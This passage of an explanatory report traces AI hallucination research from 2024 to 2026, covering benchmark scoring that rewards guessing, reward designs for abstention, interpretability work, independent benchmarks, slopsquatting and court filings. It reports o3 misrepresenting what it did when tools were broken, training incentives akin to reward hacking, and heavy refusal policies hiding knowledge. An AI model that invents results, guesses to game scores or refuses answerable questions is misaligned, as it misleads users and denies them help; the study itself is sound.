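Within months, Meta had applied the finding about unfamiliar facts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, its July 2024 report on a new family of models, cites Gekhman's paper to support the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. Meta generated questions from the pretraining text, tested which ones the model could answer, and trained it to refuse those it consistently got wrong.

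## Since late 2024: reasoning models and training models to admit ignorance

Meta trained Llama 3 to admit ignorance, but the next big advance in training, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, could have the opposite effect. Developers used it to build reasoning models, which were much better at mathematics and programming. In April 2025, OpenAI released two of them, o3 and o4-mini, and reported that both hallucinated more than its earlier reasoning model, o1.

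### The o3 reversal

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives results on PersonQA, the company's internal set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts.

| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The last column is based on the assumption that both published rates are shares of all the questions, in which case the remainder is probably mostly abstentions. On that reading, o3 attempted 29 more questions per hundred than o1, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. A user would still be better off with o3 if the harm from a wrong answer were less than about 70% of the benefit from a right one.

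OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, because smaller models know less about the world. It observed that o3 made more claims overall, accurate and inaccurate, and wrote that "more research is needed" to understand the cause. The gap was smaller on SimpleQA, where o3 got 51% of questions wrong and o1 got 44%. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, doubted that the PersonQA result deserved dozens of headlines. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of the test.

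The reward used in training is a plausible cause. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a right-or-wrong reward treats a lucky guess the same as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" the same as an error. Their team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used this reward to train a small open model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. On six other sets of questions, the model's calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right, rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after. The increase is modest and the model was already badly calibrated, so this is only weak support for this explanation of o3's behaviour.

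### Why pretraining produces errors

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues offered a more general theory of why models hallucinate and why later training fails to stop it. For pretraining, they compare writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Writing is harder, because a model that writes only valid statements must implicitly be able to reject invalid ones.

To make this precise, they imagine a test in which half the statements are valid examples from the training data and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It marks a statement as valid if that probability is greater than 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. The result is a lower bound:

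error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − *V*/*E* − δ

*V* is the number of valid responses, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The 2 appears because errors make up only half of the test. Each false statement that the model wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/*E*, which is more than twice as large. The model can also wrongly reject true statements when it gives them low probabilities. A calibrated model gives low-probability statements about as much total probability as they have in real text. If few of the possible statements are true, most of that probability must go to errors.

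A question about a stranger's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E*, the ratio of valid responses to errors, is about 0.005. A well-calibrated model that misjudged 10% of the statements in such a test would therefore give a wrong date at least 19% of the time.

A second bound covers arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed, using the share of observations that occur exactly once. Kalai and colleagues apply this to training data. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full formula subtracts small corrections, which lower the minimum to about 18% for a well-calibrated model trained on 100 million examples. Some errors of this kind would remain even if every sentence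 in the training data were true.

Under the theory, a finished product can still avoid hallucinating. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in the theory's sense, because its replies would not resemble the training data. This is no drawback for users, who need a different kind of calibration, in which a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

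Rare facts don't explain every error. People mention books and papers repeatedly, on personal web pages and in other publications, so models should learn references easily if rarity were the only problem, yet they are notorious for inventing them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, suggests that neural networks may be worse than databases at storing titles. Other errors come from the way models process text. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because it reads text in chunks instead of letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. So reasoning can reduce some errors, even though the training that produces it may encourage guessing.

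### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is asked for a birthday it doesn't know, but most tests give no credit for that answer. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a model with probability *c* of being right averages *c* points by guessing and zero by abstaining. Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score even when the model picks a birthday at random and *c* is 1/365.

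Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks used on popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users out of ten. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help solve the problem, and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An admission of ignorance could therefore score below an answer with invented facts.

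*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about four older benchmarks but distinguishes multiple-choice questions from open ones. A random guess has a good chance of scoring on a multiple-choice test, while a guess on an open question helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. The incentive to guess is therefore strongest on multiple-choice tests, and several of the tests on the leaderboards are multiple-choice.

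To remove this incentive, Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention earns zero. Answering pays if its expected score is above zero:

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *t*) gives *c*(1 − *t*) > *t*(1 − *c*), which simplifies to *c* > *t*. The model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the target.

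For a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would correspond to a target of 67%. A model that is 80% confident should answer, because the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70% confidence, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. The American SAT once used them, as have Indian entrance exams, and hallucination researchers had built tests with them. The proposal differs in telling the model the penalty and in changing the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on, instead of adding another specialised test.

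### Telling the model how it will be graded

The *Nature* version calls this an "open rubric" and tests it on SimpleQA with four leading models. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. The figures below are for questions asked in the usual way, with no mention of scoring. They are calculated from the paper's rounded scores, so they may be off by about a point.

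| Model | Normal: right / wrong / declined | With the check: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1% | 61 / 9 / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7% | 42 / 14 / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4% | 36 / 15 / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33% | 34 / 20 / 46% |

The check cut wrong answers by a third to two-thirds or more, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy alone would reject it.

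With an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested. At a penalty of zero, the gain was only one or two percentage points, and because abstaining could no longer help, the researchers had to change the check to have the model choose the better of its two answers. This shows that a developer can adapt the technique to each scoring rule, which is a weaker finding than if one fixed technique had improved scores under all of them.

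Stating the rule also helped. With a penalty of one point, GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22, without any retraining or checking. These models could evidently hold back some of their worse guesses when told that errors would lose points. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

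The small model GPT-5-mini, by contrast, declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right when given no stated rule. When told to make its best guess, it declined only 1.5%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. It attempted about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about six more right, so it had mostly been right to decline.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the main practical objection, that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't. They accept that a test with hidden penalties, set for each question, could measure whether a model recognises for itself that an error about a lift's weight limit matters more than one about an acronym. Agreeing on those penalties would be hard. The paper's three categories also leave out partial expressions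 of doubt, such as "I would guess".

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) also objects that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of hallucination, missing knowledge and a reward for answering, but do not separate them experimentally. Its design compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model should be about equally unable to recall an answer to either kind, but only the obscure questions have one. Separating the causes matters for choosing a remedy, because changing the scoring would do little about errors that come mainly from missing knowledge and poor recall.

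### Rewarding abstention in training

Developers can also change the reward itself. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a project by Meta and the universities of Virginia and Washington, gave a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. By the confidence rule, answering is then worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

The training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose one of two attempts is wrong and the other is "I don't know". A right-or-wrong reward gives both −1, so training cannot favour either. The three-way reward gives them −1 and 0, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. If one attempt is right and the other is an abstention, they score 1 and 0. The abstention is then below the average of 0.5, so the model becomes less likely to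 abstain. Training therefore encourages abstention on questions where the model only produces errors and discourages it where the model can find the answer.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, averaged over four sets of questions. The share of questions the model declined to answer is what remains after subtracting the shares it got right and wrong.

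| Training | Retrieval | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only instructions | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| None, only instructions | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without retrieval, the right-or-wrong reward had the same effect as the change from o1 to o3. The model gave more right answers and even more wrong ones, and it stopped abstaining. This is better evidence that the reward can cause such a reversal than the MIT calibration result is. However, OpenAI's training was far larger, and the company has not confirmed the cause.

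The paper's headline result is a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% on one of the four sets with retrieval. On that set, right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 8% to 24%. About a third of the fall in wrong answers therefore came from answering correctly and the rest from declining.

The drawback is greater on difficult questions. On the hardest set, without retrieval, a Qwen model of similar size declined about 91% of the questions after this training and got 3.6% right, down from 7.9%. Still, the three-way reward was more selective than R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to reply "I don't know" to any question it fails in repeated attempts. Averaged over the four sets without retrieval, both methods reduced Qwen's wrong answers to between 11% and 13%, but Qwen answered 18.6% of questions correctly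 with the three-way reward and only 9.8% with R-Tuning.

Developers can adjust this trade-off by changing the size of the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards could considerably reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. But if a model learns to abstain on every attempt at a question, all the attempts earn the same reward, and comparing them provides no signal for changing the model's behaviour. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) analyses how training with error penalties can collapse and proposes a fix. *I-CALM* (2026) avoids retraining and instead encourages an existing model to abstain based on its confidence.

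### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also give its best answer together with an estimate of how likely it is to be right. The user or the software can then decide whether to rely on it. Damani and colleagues trained a model to do this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence, the reward is:

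reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 if given with 90% confidence and −0.01 if given with 10% confidence.

The reward favors correct answers as well as accurate confidence. If an answer has a true probability *p* of being right, the model does best by reporting confidence *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model that chose answers certain to be wrong and reported 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would receive no reward. Some other standard scoring rules lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, a model could get a higher reward by giving an answer certain to be wrong.

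On the task used for training, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.03, against 0.37 with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with the ordinary reward. On the six unfamiliar sets of questions, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, against 0.46. A typical gap of 21 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy would still mislead a user who took the confidence literally.

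The researchers also trained a separate model to estimate whether the ordinary model's answers were right. It did nearly as well as RLCR, with calibration errors of 0.07 on the training task and 0.24 on the others. RLCR's practical advantage is that a company needs to run only one model. RLCR doesn't itself make the model refuse questions. Users go without an answer when someone sets a confidence threshold below which the software withholds it.

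### How Claude declines to answer

Other researchers looked inside models for the mechanism that controls whether a model answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models. The researchers identified features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, and traced how some strengthen or suppress others.

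They found that Claude declines to answer by default. A group of features leads it to reply that it lacks enough information, unless something suppresses them. When a question concerns a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses this default and Claude answers. When asked about Michael Batkin, a name it does not know, Claude declines.

The researchers then tested whether these features control the behaviour. When they activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Claude fairly consistently claimed that he plays chess. Suppressing the "can't answer" features had a similar effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer.

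The same mechanism can fail without any interference. If Claude recognises a name but knows little else about the person, the feature for familiar names may still switch off the default, and Claude invents a plausible answer. In one case, it recognised a researcher's name and credited them with a paper they did not write. Familiarity is a reasonable but imperfect guide to knowledge, so a model that relies on it will make mistakes about people who are only slightly famous.

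*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) also found that recognising names is a key part of the mechanism, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to Claude or to Anthropic's methods. Academics have continued this work with public money. The Australian Research Council helped fund *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), a study of why models hallucinate instead of abstaining.

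Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts, and that understanding the result takes a few hours of human effort for prompts of tens of words. The work explains some hallucinations about named people and things, but not how often they occur, and it has not yet given developers a tested way to reduce them.

### What developers reported about their own models

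OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, four months after o3. On prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, gpt-5-thinking made errors in 4.5% of its claims, compared with 12.7% for o3. The faster gpt-5-main showed a smaller improvement over GPT-4o. These are OpenAI's most useful figures for judging everyday use because the company did not pick the prompts for their difficulty. However, outsiders cannot repeat the test because the conversations are private.

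OpenAI also used prompts from two public tests, LongFact and FActScore. One copy of o3 listed the claims in each answer, and other copies checked them on the web in batches of ten. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with or without browsing. A grader might be expected to favour its own answers, so the use of o3 as grader does not explain gpt-5-thinking's lead. But the gain was larger than in real conversations, where gpt-5-thinking's error rate was a little over a third of o3's. OpenAI had concentrated on reducing errors in complex, open-ended answers to factual questions, and all the prompts in the public tests call for that kind of answer.

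The improvement almost disappears on short, obscure questions without web access. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking got 55% of the questions right and 40% wrong, compared with 54% and 46% for o3. Developers choose which test results to publish, and a reader who saw only one of these three comparisons would judge GPT-5's improvement very differently depending on which one it was.

OpenAI also trained gpt-5-thinking to admit when it could not do a task. The company gave the model impossible tasks, for example by disabling its web browser or removing an image the user had asked about, and rewarded it for saying it could not do them. Earlier models had often invented a result in such cases. The first three rows of the table give the share of responses that misrepresented what the model had done or seen. The last row gives the share of unanswerable or badly specified questions on which it correctly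 abstained.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions, correct abstentions | 44% | 53% |

The model improved most in situations that closely resembled its training. AbstentionBench, the outside test in the last row, covers a wider range of questions, and the model still answered nearly half of those it should have abstained on. Teaching a model to admit that an image is missing evidently helps it much less to recognise a question with a false premise.

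Google and Anthropic have emphasised different measures. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example of using SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure, which the test's creators had not intended. They credit the net score to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The companies' models differ in the same direction. In the *Nature* experiment, Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer about 1% of questions and Claude Opus 4.5 about 33%. Gemini also gave far more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones, so Claude's higher rate of declining did not make up for its more limited knowledge. The experiment used each company's default settings and did not equalise cost, so it is not a controlled ranking.

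### Whether guessing pays

The same experiment shows how competition could discourage a company from reducing errors. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied at 49% accuracy. If OpenAI alone had adopted the consistency check, GPT-5 would have fallen to 42% and looked clearly worse than its rival, even though its wrong answers would have dropped from 44% to 14%. Each answer would also have cost more, because the check requires the model to answer twice and compare the results.

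This establishes that popular rankings penalise abstention, but not that companies have rejected safer models to protect their scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimise such scores when they choose data, designs and finished models. Most of them worked at OpenAI, so they were well placed to know how one company makes these decisions, but they do not document a particular case. They cite a Stanford University AI Index report, which found that hallucination benchmarks had "struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

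Users may create a similar incentive, but the evidence is indirect. ChatGPT has a router, a program that sends each request to one of the GPT-5 models. OpenAI continuously trains it on signals including when users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often answers are correct. This training would send more requests to models that guess if users tend to switch after a model declines to answer, or to accurate models if they tend to switch after noticing an error. Users can respond only to the errors they notice, so the separate measure of correctness is important.

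OpenAI's small models are evidence that competition doesn't always reward guessing. When the company replaced o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, it accepted slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA for about a third as many wrong answers, and it presented the change as a significant improvement in abstention. It did not go nearly as far with its main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, which declined only about 5% of the questions.

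## How far error rates have fallen by independent measurement

Outside testers have less reason than developers to favour the newest model, but they still find progress hard to measure. Ideally, they would put the same questions to old and new models and grade the answers in the same way. But they replace questions once most models can answer them, and they also replace the grading software, so few results stay comparable for long.

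### A test that penalises guessing

AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from Artificial Analysis, is the best-known independent measure. Jackson and colleagues took its 6,000 questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. The test's main result is a net score, right answers minus wrong ones, on a scale from −100 to 100.

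Jackson and colleagues argue that tests of memory are still useful even though most commercial chatbots can search the web, because a model needs some knowledge to search well. When a programmer asks about "MCP", a model should recognise the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. If it looks up "Multi Client Persistence" instead, the search won't help.

When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, and even the best scores were slightly above zero. The questions are difficult, so this doesn't mean chatbots were usually wrong in everyday use.

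Claude 4.1 Opus had an Omniscience hallucination rate of 48%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on 48% of the questions it did not get right. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was near zero. Together, these figures imply that it got about a third of the questions right, got a third wrong and declined the rest.

Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the most correct answers. Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, led by the small Claude 4.5 Haiku at 28% (the announcement also gives 26%). The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high, so these models guessed at most of the questions they could not answer. Newer models did not always guess less. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, had one of the lowest rates in the test at 51%, which put its net score above those of larger and newer Kimi K2 models. Meta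 had trained the Llama 3 family to refuse questions that it consistently got wrong.

### The standings a year later

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67, in Artificial Analysis's December 2026 standings. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon tied for the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but neither was in the top three on net score. Third place went to a lower-effort setting of Fable 5.2 with 64. With a net score of at most 64 and a hallucination rate of 4%, each Gemini model can have answered no more than about 65% of the questions correctly. The table uses these figures to estimate how each model's answers divided.

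| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Omniscience hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | About a third | About a third | About a third | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | About 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, December 2026 | At most 65% | 1–4% | At least a third | 4% |

Both newer models gave far fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus, but for different reasons. Fable 5.2 knew many more answers, while Gemini 4 Carbon declined nearly everything it could not answer. (Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.2 as running with a "default fallback", which suggests that a second model may have answered some questions.)

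Which model is better again depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The best result consistent with Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures is 65% right and 1.4% wrong. Even then, Fable 5.2 would be better unless a wrong answer did more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer did good. If Gemini got fewer right, the threshold would be higher.

### New questions and new graders

The 2025 and 2026 scores come from different sets of questions. Version 1.1 of the test, introduced in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for it, half the original number. Most models score lower on version 1.1 than they did on the original, so Fable 5.2's 67 can't be compared directly with the near-zero scores of 2025. The comparison probably understates the improvement, because Fable 5.2 was tested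 on the harder set.

The hallucination rate is less sensitive to this change because it is based only on the questions a model gets wrong or declines. Suppose a model gets 3,600 of 6,000 questions right, gets 1,200 wrong and declines 1,200. Its accuracy is 60%, its net score is 40 and its hallucination rate is 50%. If the tester removes 3,000 of the questions it got right, accuracy falls to 20% and the net score to −20, but the hallucination rate is still 50%. Real models will have missed some of the questions that Artificial Analysis removed, so the rates from the two versions are only roughly comparable.

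On this measure, Google's models changed the most, from around 80% or more for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 4% for the two Gemini 4 models. Much of the change probably came in 2026, since Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. The rate for Anthropic's top-ranked model rose from 48% to about 57%. This doesn't establish that Anthropic made its models less careful, because the questions Fable 5.2 still misses are presumably harder than those Claude 4.1 Opus missed. It does mean that the fall in wrong answers from Anthropic's models came from greater knowledge rather than more frequent abstention.

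Artificial Analysis has also twice changed the language model that grades the answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the second change, in August 2026, moved most models by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests. This is weak evidence that AA-Omniscience scores held steady, because AA-Omniscience made up only 12% of the index at the time. A five-point rise in both of its components would have moved the index by 0.6 points. The company applied the new grader to all its published results, so the problem affects comparisons with older figures but not the current ranking.

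Developers could also have trained their models on the test. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions to help developers improve factual reliability, and a model trained on those questions should do better on them than on the private ones. When version 1.1 launched, the average net score across 86 models was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there is no sign that memorising published questions raised the scores.

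### Knowing more and guessing less

A developer can reduce wrong answers by giving a model more knowledge or by training it to guess less, and the first is probably much more expensive. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, studied how knowledge grows with size, using 1,400 questions that range from famous facts to the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. The study compared 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy followed this pattern, where *N* is the number of parameters and *a* and *b* are constants:

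accuracy ≈ *a* × log(*N*) + *b*

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. This is because a model has to store arbitrary facts one by one, and better reasoning can't supply a fact it hasn't stored. Recording which year from 1500 to 2025 a university was founded takes about nine bits, since nine bits can distinguish 512 possibilities. Earlier research found that language models store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

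Li also tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. It would have risen by 1.29 points a month if factual knowledge had become more compact as quickly as other abilities have. If the same is true of commercial models, whose sizes are secret, much of the gain in accuracy on AA-Omniscience came from building larger models.

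The low hallucination rate of the tiny LFM3-1.7B shows that a model does not need to be large to abstain. Training a model to decline questions can also hide its knowledge. Li found that the refusal policies of some heavily safety-tuned models could lower their measured knowledge by tens of percentage points.

Since January 2026, AA-Omniscience has been part of the Intelligence Index, which gives developers a reason to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues had found a few months earlier that popular benchmarks rarely reward abstention. Under the weights introduced in October, accuracy is worth up to 10 of the index's 100 points and a low hallucination rate up to 5. A model that knows half the answers and would guess correctly on a tenth of the rest earns 10 points if it declines every question it doesn't know, 5 for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination. If it guesses on those questions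 instead, it earns 5.5 points, all for accuracy.

### Long answers with citations

AA-Omniscience tests one fact at a time, without search. HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, is closer to how professionals use chatbots. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, medical guidelines and research papers, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions.

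To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the opening questions in each of the first three fields and checked five claims from each reply, or up to 1,500 claims per field. Checking a fixed number of claims per reply keeps the comparison fair between models that write long answers and models that write short ones. When the checking software judged whether a source supported a claim, it matched the agreed verdict of two human judges 87.9% of the time. That was better than the older SAFE checker, but the exact rates could still be off.

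The table gives the average hallucination rate over the four fields. For programming, the rate is the share of whole responses with an error.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |

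GPT-5.2's error rate was about 18% lower than GPT-5's, and the drop between the thinking versions was 17%. Every model answered the same questions and was graded by the same checker, so this is cleaner evidence of progress than the two versions of AA-Omniscience provide, although it covers only one company and the few months between the two releases.

Adding search reduced errors more than moving to a newer model did. It halved Claude's average error rate and cut its rate on medical guidelines from 85.6% to 29.2%. The rates without search were so high partly because the test required citations, which the models had to recall from memory. In programming, search halved GPT-5.2-thinking's rate to 15.8% but raised Claude's from 25.7% to 29.0%.

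Longer reasoning had less consistent effects. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium effort, then fell to 25.7% at high effort. Claude stayed at about 45% at every setting. Both models cited more sources when they reasoned longer, which gave them more chances to make mistakes.

Single-question tests also miss errors that build up over a conversation. In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates tended to rise in later replies. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later, which suggests that models were relying on their own earlier mistakes. In programming conversations, rates tended to fall, probably because users' requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

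In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues compared real but obscure artworks and research papers with ones they had invented. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and to give false answers about the real ones. This fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can suppress Claude's tendency to decline. The result also means that a test using only invented subjects would overstate how often models decline when they don't know the answer.

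### Invented software packages

Programmers often install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker finds out which names models tend to invent, registers one and publishes malware under it. A programmer who installs that package on a model's advice then installs the malware.

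Spracklen and colleagues measured the problem in 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same roughly 40,000 programming requests to five newer models (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026).

| Model | Share of packages mentioned that did not exist |
|---|---|
| 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, the best model | 3.59% |
| 2024: average of commercial models | 5.2% |
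| 2024: average of open models | 21.7% |
| 2026: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
| 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| 2026: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| 2026: DeepSeek V3.2, an open model | 4.80% |
| 2026: GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |

None of the newer models beat the best one from 2024. DeepSeek V3.2's rate was far below the earlier average for open models, but that average covered a range of models and V3.2 was among the strongest of its time. Churilov warns that smaller open models may still have rates like those of 2024.

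A change in method may also make the 2026 models look better than they are. Churilov first used the fixed lists of package names that Spracklen and colleagues had published, and found rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. In November 2026, Churilov checked the names against the live registries and removed false alarms, such as correct code in which a package's import name differs from the name used to install it. This lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. If the 2024 figures contain similar false alarms, GPT-4 Turbo's true rate was below 3.59%, and all five newer models did worse. The test requests may also have been in the newer models' training data, because Spracklen and colleagues released them in January 2025.

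However, Churilov did not test the models at their best. GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning, the two Claude models ran without extended thinking, and none of the five could look up a package before recommending it. Software that checks a registry could easily catch most invented names. An invented package also normally fails to install, so a programmer or coding agent will notice and try another. These errors may therefore do customers little harm until an attacker registers the name.

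Of 2,282 package names that the models invented, 25 were on a registry about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach customers of several companies at once.

### News answers and court filings

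Journalists have repeatedly audited chatbots' answers about the news. In February 2025, the BBC published its journalists' assessment of answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 news questions. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, then organised a larger audit in 18 countries. In October 2025, they reported significant problems in 45% of about 3,000 answers.

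The fall from 51% to 45% is poor evidence of progress, because the second, larger audit used different questions, more languages and many new assessors. Both figures also include faults other than hallucination, such as missing context. In the second audit, 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims circulating online. In some prompts it asks neutrally about the claim, while in others it assumes the claim is true or asks for help spreading it. In August 2024, ten leading chatbots repeated the false claim in 18% of their responses, corrected it in 51%, and gave no answer in 31%. A year later, they repeated it in 35%, corrected it in 65%, and always answered.

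This resembles the change from o1 to o3, in which fewer abstentions led to more right and more wrong answers. Many of the chatbots gained web search between the two audits, which let them respond to recent claims but also pick up falsehoods from unreliable pages. The audits used different false claims, so part of the change may be due to harder material.

Courts provide a record of errors that got past both the model and its user. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions involving false material generated by AI, much of it invented citations. By the end of 2025, it contained several hundred decisions, compared with a handful in 2023, the year of *Mata v. Avianca*. This growth doesn't mean that models became less accurate, because the number of recorded cases depends on four things:

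recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with an invented citation × share in which nobody removes it × share in which a court notices and records it

If lawyers and people representing themselves wrote ten times as many filings with AI, and the share containing an invented citation fell by 80%, the number of recorded cases would still double. The count can also rise because users check less carefully as models improve, or because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for fake cases. The count is useful evidence of harm, but nobody can derive an error rate from it without knowing how many filings people wrote with AI.

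### How large the fall was

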